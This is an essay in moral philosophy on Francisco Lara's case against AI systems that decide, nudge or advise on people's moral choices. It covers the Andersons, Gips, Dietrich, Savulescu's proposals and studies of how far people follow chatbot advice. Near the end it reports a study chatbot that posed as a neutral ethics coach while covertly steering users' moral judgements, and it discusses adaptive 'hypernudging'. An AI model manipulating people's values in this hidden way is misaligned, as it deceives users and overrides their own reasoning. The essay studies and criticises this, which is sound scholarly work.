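# Francisco Lara's case against AI systems that make or advise on our moral decisions

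## The proposals Lara opposes

Moral enhancement means deliberately making people morally better through education, biology or technology. The modern debate began around the turn of the century and has mostly concerned biological methods such as drugs, brain stimulation and, perhaps one day, genetic changes. A smaller literature developed later on whether artificial intelligence could make people morally better instead. Francisco Lara, professor of moral philosophy at the University of Granada, thinks it could, but only by training people to judge for themselves. He therefore opposes most of the other proposals in that literature, which would have machines make moral decisions for us, steer us towards good ones or tell us what our own values require.

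In *As a researcher*, Lara dates the start of his career to 1991 and a doctoral thesis on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. He wrote on animals, stem cells and war before he turned to enhancement. In 2017 he visited Newcastle University, where Jan Deckers shared his doubts about biotechnology, and the two trace their work on AI to that visit. Lara and Deckers (2019) made their argument together in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, and Lara (2021) developed it alone in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu is an author of both advisor proposals that they criticise. Savulescu has also worked with Lara. They published a book on human enhancement together in 2021, and the University of Granada lists both Savulescu and Deckers on the team of a project that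 Lara led.

Lara turned to AI because he was dissatisfied with proposals to improve people morally by biological means. Lara and Deckers grant that religion, literature and ethical teaching work slowly, and that part of the difficulty is biological. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu had concluded that people's biology should be changed, by compulsion if necessary, because a moral psychology that evolved for a very different society cannot cope with the dangers of this one. Lara and Deckers reply that substances such as oxytocin are meant to increase trust and cooperation, but trusting untrustworthy people may be no improvement. They add that morality also requires interpretation, deliberation and reasons. Lara also objects that changing the nervous system directly bypasses reasoning, even when the patient consents. He concedes that a drug might one day remove a selfish person's blind spots and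 still leave that person to deliberate, but he doubts that anyone will achieve such precision soon. AI looked safer because it does not change motives, at least directly.

### What Lara means by autonomy

Lara objects to machines for the same reason he objects to drugs, and his objection depends on a particular idea of autonomy. The bioethicist John Harris had argued that moral bio-enhancement would take away the "freedom to fall", the possibility of doing wrong. Lara does not rely on this argument. He sides with Savulescu and Persson, who imagine a "God Machine", a computer that lets people act freely so long as they do no great harm or injustice. Savulescu and Persson think people under the God Machine still act freely, even though they have fewer options. We do not usually think someone whose conscience rules out a betrayal is less free than someone who would consider it.

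Lara understands autonomy as self-determination, which means that the individual, not an external will, governs the action. Autonomy has two conditions. First, a person must identify with the values behind the action after some rational consideration, which means standing back from the desires and preferences they happen to have acquired and asking whether they endorse them. Someone who gives because a device has made them generous fails this condition. Second, the person must have the confidence, resolve and self-control to act on those values. Someone who has decided after reflection that they value generosity, but never gives anything away, fails this one.

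It follows that a machine violates autonomy when the person's reasons for acting come from outside them, not merely when it closes off wrong acts. Lara likewise takes the goal of enhancement to be greater competence to make one's own decisions, and Lara and Deckers write that better conduct matters because it reflects a better agent. A reader who cares chiefly about the victims of bad conduct need not accept this. Lara acknowledges that defenders of bio-enhancement could say that gains in well-being outweigh some loss of autonomy. He declines to settle the point and asks only whether AI could bring the same gains without the loss.

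### The case for handing decisions over

The argument for delegating moral decisions to AI starts with people's poor judgement. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson observe in Scientific American that people get carried away by emotion and favour themselves and those close to them. The Andersons suggest that a properly trained machine could be impartial, and could take human emotions into account without having any.

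James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, had put the point about favouritism into arithmetic in a paper for a 1991 workshop. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, says that a robot reasoning from consequences would need a description of the world, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting what each would bring about, and a method of evaluating the result. The ethics sits in the evaluation, which has the general form

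Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the happiness or good that person *i* would have in the resulting situation and wᵢ is the weight that person *i* receives. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and others something positive. The utilitarian ideal is equal weights, and Gips doubts that many people live up to it: would you sacrifice a close relative so that two strangers in a distant country could live? Utilitarianism is also relentless, since every restaurant meal and cinema ticket is money that could have fed or inoculated a child. Few human beings live flawlessly as moral saints, he writes, "But a robot could."

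Lara and Deckers say the attraction of such a machine is that it would be always impartial, consistent and free of emotional influence, and would never tire of working out what is right. They cite Gips, though the wording is theirs, and Lara later places him among those who would have machines override or correct human decisions. Gips himself is more tentative. He imagines a government or a philanthropist releasing thousands of ethical robots to help people, wonders whether we would like the consequences, and then suggests that such a robot might serve best as an advisor that explains its advice. The argument from impartiality is still serious. If morality requires weighing everyone equally, and people reliably favour their own, then a machine that did weigh everyone equally would get some things right that we get wrong.

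The philosopher Eric Dietrich draws an extreme conclusion from the same premise. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, he argues that people grow morally by making what he calls the Copernican turn, which is recognizing that others are like oneself and so matter too, since one matters oneself. He thinks we have a duty to get better at this, but that evolution limits how far we can, because it gave us strong preferences for kin, for our own group and for mating, and these lead to child abuse, racism and rape. In his view, machines without that ancestry could complete the turn at once. He considers human intelligence, with its art and science, worth preserving, but not human beings themselves, given their moral limits. He concludes that we ought to build the machines and then "exit, stage left".

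Much of this depends on whether the machines would feel sympathy, which Dietrich regards as necessary to morality. He argues that human beings are themselves conscious machines, so anyone who builds a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly get consciousness "for free". But he admits that nobody knows what mechanisms produce consciousness, and even if humans are conscious machines, other intelligent machines might not be conscious. His account of sympathy is weaker still, because he first treats sympathy as part of the Copernican turn and later as a result of it. In any case, Dietrich's plan would replace people rather than improve them, which is why Lara and Deckers focus mostly on a less drastic version.

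Lara and Deckers call that version exhaustive enhancement. People leave their moral decisions entirely to machines and obey them. A designer configures the system with a conception of morality he considers valid, and from then on everyone, including the designer, is passive. Lara and Deckers distinguish two ways to enforce the machine's decisions. In the direct model, the machine controls behaviour itself, for example through a brain implant. In the indirect model, people can still disobey, but a machine or a political system punishes them if they do. The God Machine resembles the direct model in that it makes certain acts impossible, but it intervenes only to prevent grave wrongs.

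### Moral AI

AI advisors are meant to keep the machine's strengths while leaving the decision to the person. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) propose a "moral AI" that would monitor, prompt and advise. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Klincewicz (2016) quotes their chapter at length before criticising it, and describes a set of subsystems. One monitors the surroundings for morally relevant information, another alerts the user to morally important situations, an adviser suggests what to do, and an observer tracks what the user does.

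Some of the help concerns the state a person is in when he decides. Lara and Deckers, drawing on the same chapter, mention lack of sleep, a long gap since the last meal, exhaustion, unusual hormone levels, drugs, heat and noise. In Savulescu and Maslen's own example, high testosterone and sleep deprivation make people more likely to reach utilitarian verdicts, so the system could warn a sleep-deprived user that his present view of its advice may not match his more enduring principles. It could also warn of bias, for instance by prompting someone making a decision about fairness to blind himself to gender where he can.

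The user gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a long list that includes benevolence, not harming others, fairness, legality, protection of the environment, family and keeping promises. To calculate its advice, the system scores each course of action on each value, from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises), and multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value. Savulescu and Maslen imagine someone who gives 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to the environment. Suppose this person must break a minor law to avoid injuring someone. If the system simply adds up the weighted scores, breaking the law gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and obeying it gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the advice is to break it. A user who reversed the first two weights would be advised to obey it. The sum has the same form as Gips's, except that the weights apply to values and the user sets them.

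Savulescu and Maslen distinguish this from "strong" moral AI. They propose the weak kind, which "gathers, computes and updates data" to assist human decisions. Lara and Deckers equate the strong kind with exhaustive enhancement. On Klincewicz's reading, a strong moral AI would presumably be designed for moral agency, or at least for a human capacity for moral reasoning. The two readings don't always pick out the same machines, because a machine that reasoned as well as any person might still only give advice, and police could enforce the decisions of one that reasoned poorly.

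A standard objection to moral enhancement is that nobody can agree on a single account of right action. The proposal doesn't require such agreement, because each system would work from its own user's values. Savulescu and Maslen add that moral AI would increase autonomy, because it would prompt people to reflect on and assent to their values and equip them to follow those values more successfully. Lara defines autonomy in a very similar way, as reflection followed by self-control. So when he denies that such a system does much for autonomy, he disagrees with them much more about what using it would do to people than about what autonomy is.

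### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from smaller failures than Dietrich does. Someone who wants to recycle a cup often does not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin will go, so through ignorance and haste he falls short of a standard he accepts. People fall short in the same way when choosing eggs and fair trade coffee. Racist intuitions also lead people to judgements that their own egalitarian principles would condemn, and weakness of will or low blood sugar can keep them from acting on even a good judgement.

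Giubilini and Savulescu model their remedy on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer. In Firth's theory of what moral statements mean, to call an act right is roughly to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. He gave this observer six features. Critics complained that no human being could have them, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software might come closer, with some changes.

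| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | Drops this, and collects only facts that matter given the user's values |
| Omnipercipient: able to imagine and use all the information at once | Drops this too, for the same reason, though it can handle far more information than a person |
| Disinterested | Keeps it, unless the user tells it to favour someone |
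| Dispassionate | Keeps it, though it may advise on which emotions suit a situation |
| Consistent | Keeps it: the same criteria, facts and request yield the same advice |
| Normal in all other respects | Drops it, since software is not a person; the person and the advisor together are "normal" |

The change to the first two features also makes the artificial moral advisor partly relativist. Firth's observer was absolute, meaning that its judgements did not refer to anyone's particular point of view. Firth could not tell his observer which facts were morally relevant, because that would have assumed the definition of morality he was looking for. A working device needs some test of relevance, and Giubilini and Savulescu let the user supply it. The advisor's "you ought to do this" therefore means "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

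Their main illustration is a search for a restaurant. An ordinary phone app takes in information about the city, models it as a map, picks out the places that meet the user's criteria and returns the ones that are near, cheap and decent. A user who cares about animals can add the criterion that the restaurant serve only vegetarian food or only meat from non-intensive farms. The software then goes through the same four steps, with only the content of the criterion changed. An American app from the Humane Eating Project already did something similar. Without such help people choose badly, since a restaurant's name or the colour of its sign can sway them while they think they are following their principles.

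Few people could write their principles down for a machine, so the advisor could ask users questions, for instance about animal welfare or fair trade, store the answers and work out rules for later use. It could also consider a partner's values when booking a table for two. It could offer several options instead of a single instruction, ranking them by how well they meet the user's standards and marking the best one.

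Other users might prefer a version prepared by experts. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a person who wants to be a good Catholic but does not know which principles apply in which circumstances. That person could choose an advisor with criteria from a Catholic moral expert. A utilitarian philosopher could help program another version. A pool of experts would set basic moral filters for every version, so that the advisor would not, for example, recommend killing or stealing. Killing is permissible in rare cases, such as in defence of others, and Giubilini and Savulescu accept that an early advisor could not guide users in those cases. They think the filters can be justified without proof that morality is objective, because liberal societies already enforce respect for life and tolerance on people who reject them, and the software would do the same.

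Giubilini and Savulescu expect that the advice will sometimes seem wrong to the person who gets it. They count this as a benefit because it would push the user towards reflective equilibrium, the coherence people reach by adjusting their principles and their particular judgements to each other. Suppose a utilitarian is advised to give half his income to charity. He might decide that he has been too easy on himself, or settle for giving a third. Either way he is seeking narrow reflective equilibrium, within one moral outlook. If he concludes that utilitarianism asks too much and begins to weigh it against religious or duty-based views, he is seeking wide reflective equilibrium.

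This is also part of why Giubilini and Savulescu say the advisor would "respect and indeed enhance" autonomy. It helps people follow their own moral perspective as well as possible, within the filters, and leaves them free to reject its recommendations. But they regard ethical relativism as indefensible and call the neutral, relativist advisor a practical first step. Later versions might suggest what admired moral leaders had chosen in similar situations, and could persuade as well as advise.

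### How Lara classifies the proposals

Lara and Deckers classify proposals for AI moral enhancement by how much the user takes part. In exhaustive enhancement, the user only obeys the machine. In auxiliary enhancement, their term for moral AI and the artificial moral advisor, the user supplies the values and may refuse the recommendation, but the machine does the deliberating. In Socratic enhancement, their alternative, the user deliberates in dialogue with a machine that questions his reasoning and gives no moral verdict. The labels overlap somewhat, since Lara and Deckers also describe their own assistant as an auxiliary aid.

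In 2021 Lara classified the proposals again, using autonomy as the criterion. He now called the exhaustive systems "ethics machines", and his ethical advisors were the same two proposals as before. Between these categories he put nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that make one option more likely without forbidding the others, such as making the apples in a cafeteria easier to see. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin had suggested, as an illustration, companion robots that would encourage attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. Such a robot does not fit exhaustive enhancement, because it gives no orders and its owner may ignore it. It also differs from an advisor, which works from values its owner has chosen.

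Lara objects to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to move people towards a moral position the designer has chosen, but he allows that others may even increase autonomy by making a person more reflective. One example is Klincewicz's later proposal for social robots that would use the Stoics' practical advice to free people from rumination and from worry about things beyond their control.

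## Objections to letting machines make moral decisions

Lara and Deckers make five objections to exhaustive enhancement, in which people obey the machine. They argue that people do not agree on which moral theory to build into it, that designers make mistakes and hardware malfunctions, that a computer is not a moral agent, that moral progress would stop, and that morality itself would be lost.

### Whose morality goes into the machine

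A designer has to build some conception of morality into the system, and philosophers disagree about which one is right. Utilitarians judge acts by the welfare they produce, deontologists by duties, contractualists by principles people could agree to, and virtue ethicists by character. These theories sometimes recommend different actions, so whichever one the designer picks, some people will have to obey orders they think wrong. Lara and Deckers also worry that whoever builds the system might use it for their own ends.

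Designers could try to get around the problem by building several systems, such as a utilitarian one and a deontological one, and letting people choose. Lara and Deckers think this makes matters worse, because people who hand over their decisions to different machines give up the chance of ever agreeing. That seems a little too strong, since people could still argue about which machine to obey, though they would have less and less experience of making moral decisions themselves.

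Another way would be to skip moral theory and build the system from judgements that people actually make. Lara and Deckers ascribe this aim to the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents saw unavoidable crashes and chose whom the car should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the possible victims, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia,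 and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster.

Lara and Deckers treat this variation as a serious obstacle to exhaustive enhancement. The survey supports them less than they suggest, because the differences are mostly in how strong the preferences are. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion did not reverse the direction of any of the nine preferences. The content of some preferences is a better reason for doubt. Respondents tended to spare executives over homeless people, and this bias towards high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. That would not be a good rule for a car even if more people agreed on it. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attacks the idea of finding out what the public prefers and programming vehicles to match, and calls the assumptions behind it "breathtakingly reckless".

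Awad and colleagues are more cautious than either criticism implies. They say that public preferences need not be the "primary arbiter" of policy, and warn that their respondents chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They also note that a German ethics commission had ruled out distinctions by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the survey. Still, they hope communities will decide what is right and then make sure machines "unerringly follow" those preferences, so Lara and Deckers have some grounds for their reading.

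### Errors by designers and hardware

Even if everyone agreed on a moral theory, a programming error could direct people, including the designer, to do things that don't follow from the designer's values. Defenders might call this extremely unlikely, but Lara and Deckers reply that a short circuit could alter the system even if the programmers had made no mistake.

Machines could make moral mistakes, but this is a weak objection by itself, because people often make them too and a machine would only have to make fewer. The objection is stronger against a single system that everyone obeys, because the same mistake would then occur everywhere. If the machine controlled behaviour directly, people who noticed the mistake could not refuse to act on it.

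A stronger reply from defenders is that an autonomous moral agent with better moral abilities than ours would find and correct such faults. Lara and Deckers therefore have to deny that a computer could be such an agent.

### Geoff and the mussels

A defender could say that machines might become moral agents gradually, as children do. Lara and Deckers answer that children come to reject some of what they grew up with, often in spite of their parents, whereas a computer switches to different algorithms only if someone designed it to.

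Lara and Deckers illustrate the difference between imitating moral reasoning and understanding it with a man called Geoff, whose family ate mussels every Friday night and who thinks eating them is fine. On an island with no chip shop, he finds mussels on the beach and happily cooks them. A computer could imitate his reasoning that, since he approves of other people killing mussels for food and he is a person too, he must approve of doing it himself to be consistent. But Lara and Deckers think the computer would rely on consistency only because someone had programmed it to, without grasping why consistency matters morally.

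Lara and Deckers draw on Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic judgements. An analytic judgement is true by definition. "All bodies are extended" is analytic because taking up space is part of what it means to be a body. A synthetic judgement, such as "all bodies are heavy", adds something that the definition does not contain. "It is good to be consistent" is synthetic because someone who denies it makes no logical error. Lara and Deckers grant that some computers can imitate analytic judgements reliably and synthetic ones less reliably, but hold that morality depends on actually making synthetic judgements.

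In a second version of the story, the animals on the beach look like mussels but belong to a species that no human has seen before. Geoff decides to treat them as he treats mussels. He can use their resemblance to mussels or their behaviour as a guide, but Lara and Deckers say he would be wrong to fix his criteria in advance, since he might learn something that changes which facts matter. If the animals said "cook me" just as he was about to put them in boiling water, he might change his mind, presumably because they can speak rather than because of what they say. Lara and Deckers expect that a computer would keep advising him to treat the animals as mussels.

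This argument combines two claims that need separate answers. One is that computers can only imitate such judgements by using parameters "specified ahead of time", a phrase Lara and Deckers take from the physicist Roger Penrose. They accept that a computer might recognise a human face it had never encountered and give it the same moral significance as other faces, but they doubt that it could notice a new kind of morally relevant fact.

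The language models of 2025 and 2026 make this claim hard to maintain. Developers usually fix a model's numerical parameters before a conversation begins, but those parameters are not a list of morally relevant features, and nobody has to write a rule about talking shellfish. Given a description of Geoff's beach, a current model can point out that an animal that speaks may well have a mind and that he should stop. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers gave a chatbot an event to discuss and some broad considerations, such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, and it had to work out in conversation how these applied. Lara remarked in 2021 that the language model GPT-3 could perform a range of tasks from a few instructions and examples. Both models and people like Geoff can still miss what matters in a strange case.

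The other claim is that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity. Lara and Deckers say they know of no computer more sensitive to people's moral interests than a deckchair. Better performance does not refute this claim, because a model could give Geoff excellent advice without feeling anything. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins point out in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) that some scholars also regard emotions as necessary for moral judgement.

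But Lara and Deckers do not show that a machine could never have emotions. They doubt that molecules assembled by human beings could have the required sensitivity. People are made of molecules too, so Lara and Deckers need to explain why it matters who assembled them. Kant's distinction does not help them, because "This mussel is heavy" is also a synthetic judgement, and a computer connected to a kitchen scale can get it right.

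If moral judgement requires emotion, an unfeeling machine is not really making moral judgements, but its instructions might still be good. Lara and Deckers conclude that simply doing what the machine tells us would be inadvisable, but this depends on their expectation that it would get Geoff's second case wrong. If it gets such cases right, its lack of feeling is no reason to ignore its instructions.

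### A morality that stops changing

Many people in the nineteenth century held views about slavery and the role of women that few would defend now, and some of today's views will probably look just as bad one day. Lara and Deckers argue that a machine that can only simulate moral judgement would leave us with a fixed morality. Following Mill, they say that progress needs dissent and that nobody can challenge the machine's morality without rival proposals. In *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Herzog (2021) fears that even preliminary systems could narrow the range of ethical arguments people use.

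An obvious reply, which Lara and Deckers do not discuss, is that developers could update the machine, for example by retraining it on newer moral opinions. But those opinions have to come from people who think for themselves, and if everyone obeyed the machine, each new version would learn from people who had been following the last one. The problem would be much smaller if only some people consulted the machine on some questions, because everyone else could still disagree with it.

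### Losing the ability to judge

Lara and Deckers present their final objection as a dilemma. If human beings cannot know right from wrong, they would have to follow the machine on blind faith, whereas morality depends on people reaching their positions by reasoning. If at least some people can know right from wrong, they might lose that ability by obeying the machine.

"Blind faith" fairly describes the first possibility. Patients often trust doctors without following their reasons, but they can see whether people recover. Someone with no knowledge of right and wrong cannot check a machine's moral record in that way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins similarly argue that if a machine discovered moral truths nobody had known, people would have to take it on faith that the machine was better than they were.

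The dilemma is less convincing when applied to people who judge well in easy cases and badly in hard ones, which is probably most of us. They could test the machine on the easy cases and, if it did well, trust it on the hard ones. They would still be deferring to the machine, accepting its verdict because of where it came from without grasping the reasons for it, but not blindly, because they would have tested it first. The main objection to this kind of deference is what it would do to their own judgement.

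Here Lara and Deckers rely on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) sets out her argument that people acquire moral skills, like practical skills, by doing particular things repeatedly and getting feedback. A nurse learns to care well by talking to, touching and empathising with patients, so a robot that took over this work would take away the chance to learn. But Vallor welcomes robots that relieve carers of overburdening tasks and leave them free to care for patients.

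Losing moral skills to technology matters more than losing many other skills, which people give up without much regret. *Rage against the authority machines* gives the example of people who rely on GPS and lose some of their sense of direction, but may become better at using digital devices. Reading a map is valuable only for getting somewhere, while moral skills are also valuable in themselves because they help to form a virtuous character. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins appeal to Aristotle, who thought that a good life requires moral understanding gained through practice.

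There is little direct evidence on whether moral deskilling happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* proposes philosophical analysis and psychological experiments on the grounds that researchers cannot wait for a long-term study of moral automation.

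The evidence on other skills is better. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised controlled trials with 1,222 participants on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance in the short term, but when people who had used it worked without it, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers.

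*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated AI assistant. People used the assistant more when help was easier to request, and those who requested help did worse once it was gone. People who ask for help may be weaker solvers to begin with, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one. The researchers think the problem depends on how much independent thinking people keep doing, and not necessarily on AI use itself. Under exhaustive enhancement, people would do no independent thinking about moral decisions.

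These results make moral deskilling more plausible but do not establish it. Puzzles and mathematics problems have answers that an experimenter can mark, and poor performance soon after losing help may reflect reduced effort more than lost ability. Moral judgement also involves noticing that someone needs help and caring about it, which a reading test does not measure. Liu's finding about giving up is probably the most applicable to moral judgement, since hard moral questions also take patience. No experiment has tested anything close to a lifetime of obeying a machine, so the effects of exhaustive enhancement could be much larger.

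### If the machine were always right

If a machine never made a moral mistake, the objections about disagreement, error and progress would disappear. Anyone who disagreed with it would be wrong, there would be no errors to correct, and it would not matter that its morality never changed. These are objections to imposing values that may be mistaken. The machine might still lack emotions, but that would give nobody a reason to disobey it.

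Even if machines reasoned better about morality, the objection that people would lose their own moral judgement would remain, since they would do the right thing without understanding why. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that better moral reasoning in machines might not be a good reason to use them. Lara's concern about autonomy would remain too, because people who merely obey still get their reasons from outside themselves, however good the orders are.

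### Systems that steer

Lara has the same concern about some nudges, even though they give no orders. He accepts nudges that get people to stop and think, such as a warning to take time before acting, but not those that exploit mental shortcuts. People can still refuse the second kind, but he considers this freedom minimal because these nudges work by bypassing deliberation.

The Stoic robots he approves of come from Klincewicz's *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019). Such a robot might ask its owner how much control she has over something in the news, or whether she has reviewed her day. If it detects from her language that she is brooding on the past, it might suggest a more positive side of what happened. It could also ask her to imagine losing something she values, such as a favourite cup, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised. Epictetus recommended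 the same exercise for one's wife and children, but Klincewicz thinks a robot should not ask a happily married father to imagine his family dead.

Lara contrasts them with the companion robots in Borenstein and Arkin (2015), *Robotic Nudges*. One might smile when a child shares toys, look disappointed when the child refuses, and encourage play with less familiar children. Another might check an adult's calendar and suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign in her free time. Borenstein and Arkin connect these nudges to Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged.

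The contrast is less clear than Lara makes it. Klincewicz says his nudges prompt conscious reflection but are ultimately meant to influence "lower-level mechanisms". He favours humanoid robots partly because they can engage people's emotions. His robots also promote a particular view of what is good, since the Stoics measured progress by how far a person's concern extends beyond family and neighbours to the whole human race. Someone who puts family first could reject that view.

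Borenstein and Arkin discuss a robot that nudges its owner only in ways the owner has deliberately chosen. A woman who has thought about it and asked for reminders to give to charity is acting on her own values, and the reminders help her follow them, so it is hard to see what Lara could object to. Borenstein and Arkin also consider a robot that nudges by default until the owner changes the setting and one that the owner cannot switch off, and Lara's objection is stronger against both. It is weaker for small children, whom adults steer all the time, and Lara asks for active participation only from learners of "an advanced age".

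AI worries Lara more than ordinary nudging because it can adapt. A cafeteria displays its apples the same way to everyone, and anyone can see how. An AI assistant could learn from one person's past behaviour and keep changing how it presents her options, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging". Lara argues that the machine learning behind these nudges would be too opaque for the public to scrutinise them. Some writers think that being open to such scrutiny is what keeps nudging from being manipulative.

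The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* adapted to each person in a simple way. Its instructions described it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position". People rated an immoral event from 1 to 9, and the chatbot then tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5, without telling them which way it was pushing. It was instructed to use questions, comparisons and ethical considerations, so it did not need to exploit a mental shortcut. Someone could reflect on real reasons and still not know that the chatbot had chosen those reasons to change her mind.

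## Objections to advisors that apply the user's own values

Lara grants that moral AI and the artificial moral advisor are better for their users than a machine that gives orders, because the values come from the user, who can refuse the advice or change the values at any time. Lara and Deckers write that the user does not lose autonomy "at any stage", and Lara later calls these advisors an advance on both ethics machines and nudges. But he doubts that they increase autonomy much. He thinks the user stays passive while the machine reasons, and is unlikely to question the values again once they are in the machine.

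### If the machine stopped working

Suppose someone cares about animals and her AI advisor tells her which eggs to buy. She only has to decide whether to buy them, and she can do that without knowing how the recommendation follows from her concern for animals. Lara and Deckers therefore think that her moral skills would improve very little. If the advisor stopped working, they suggest, her decisions might be hardly better than before she had it, because its purpose was to help her make the right decisions, not to make her a better moral agent.

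Lara and Deckers object that these advisors fail to train the user's judgement, so that without the advisor she would decide no better than she did before using it. Moral deskilling would leave her deciding worse than before. Their objection is therefore easier to defend, but it is also milder, because many useful things don't train the people they help. A prescription, for example, doesn't make the patient any better at medicine. Giubilini and Savulescu want to help people who know what they value but lack a relevant fact, such as which bin a cup belongs in. The objection matters more when it is hard to weigh the values themselves, for example when someone must break a promise to help a stranger.

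Lara adds that a user who accepts the advice has not come to identify with it through reflection. But someone who has thought hard about her values and leaves the calculation to a machine might identify with the result, much as she accepts a total from a calculator. Lara says that users could choose their values without reflection, while Savulescu and Maslen expect the system to prompt it. Users can reflect before entering weights between 0 and 1 on a form, but they don't have to, so each view could be right about some users.

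### Values that stay as the user entered them

Lara and Deckers also object that the system would recommend whatever fits the user's values and would not encourage the user to question them. Users could rank their values differently or switch to another version of the system, but Lara and Deckers think few would. People are already reluctant to change their moral values, and might be more so if they thought a reliable machine had based its advice on them. It is also unclear how a person with a Catholic advisor and a person with a utilitarian one would come to agree.

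In a passage that Lara and Deckers cite, Savulescu and Maslen concede that using moral AI might encourage deference more than "deeper reflection". This is awkward for their claim that moral AI increases autonomy, which depends partly on its getting people to reflect.

The values in moral AI can change, however. As Klincewicz describes the proposal, the system could adjust the weights the user gives his values to match his behaviour, so someone who keeps putting legality before fairness would get advice that does the same. Lara does not discuss this feature, but it seems to make his worry worse. If a man values fairness but keeps failing to act on it, his advisor would gradually give fairness less weight, even though he had not questioned any of his values.

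### Whether Lara describes the artificial moral advisor fairly

Lara says that users of the artificial moral advisor must choose a version that fits their values, but in Giubilini and Savulescu's paper this is only one option, for people who want experts to choose the principles for them. The advisor could instead question users and suggest ethical criteria they had not considered, which Giubilini and Savulescu think could help people develop morally. It could also rank several options, or encourage reflection and empathy through personal stories and games. Lara and Deckers mention reflective equilibrium, but they say users reach it by choosing, for example, the Catholic version and balancing it against other views. They don't mention that, for Giubilini and Savulescu, it comes mainly from users receiving advice that seems wrong to them.

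The description is incomplete, but some of the missing features would do little to answer Lara's objections. The advisor asks questions mainly to collect instructions, and it stores the answers, so the user has to think about each question only once. It does not ask why animals matter, or whether the same reason rules out leather shoes. Ranking gives the user more options, but a ranked list of restaurants doesn't include the reasons for its order.

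A better answer is that counterintuitive advice can make users question their values, so Lara and Deckers are wrong to suggest that the advisor would do nothing to encourage this. For example, a utilitarian whose advisor tells him to give away half his income can't easily accept the verdict without asking whether it follows from his principles.

But this only works when the user thinks the advice is wrong. A user who trusts the advisor completely may not object, and most people have no intuitions about recycling bins that the advice could contradict. The utilitarian also has to revise his views largely by himself. If he settles on giving a third, he may have found a flaw in his principle or he may just want to keep the money, and the example doesn't require him to say which. Giubilini and Savulescu want the advisor to remember his revised criteria, so that later advice fits his considered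 judgements better. As the advisor learns, its advice will surprise him less often, so he will have fewer occasions to reflect.

### How far people follow moral advice from AI

Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal depends on people stopping to think when advice conflicts with their intuitions. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested something close to this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Most people ordinarily say no. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing him. Only some of the advice included an argument, and the experimenters attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table gives the share who then said that pushing the stranger was right.

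| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

People rated advice with an argument as more plausible, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and find it plausible afterwards. This is a problem for Giubilini and Savulescu, because most of those who received the advice to push agreed with it, even though it goes against most people's intuitions. It also lends some support to the concession about deference. However, the participants read a short transcript about an imaginary case and could not talk to the chatbot, which had produced its answers in December 2022.

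*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading counterarguments from a language model. No comparison group received counterarguments from a person, so the result doesn't show that participants changed their judgements because the counterarguments came from an AI.

People seem much harder to persuade when their own money is at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors. Participants rated the chatbot as considerably more rational,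 trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

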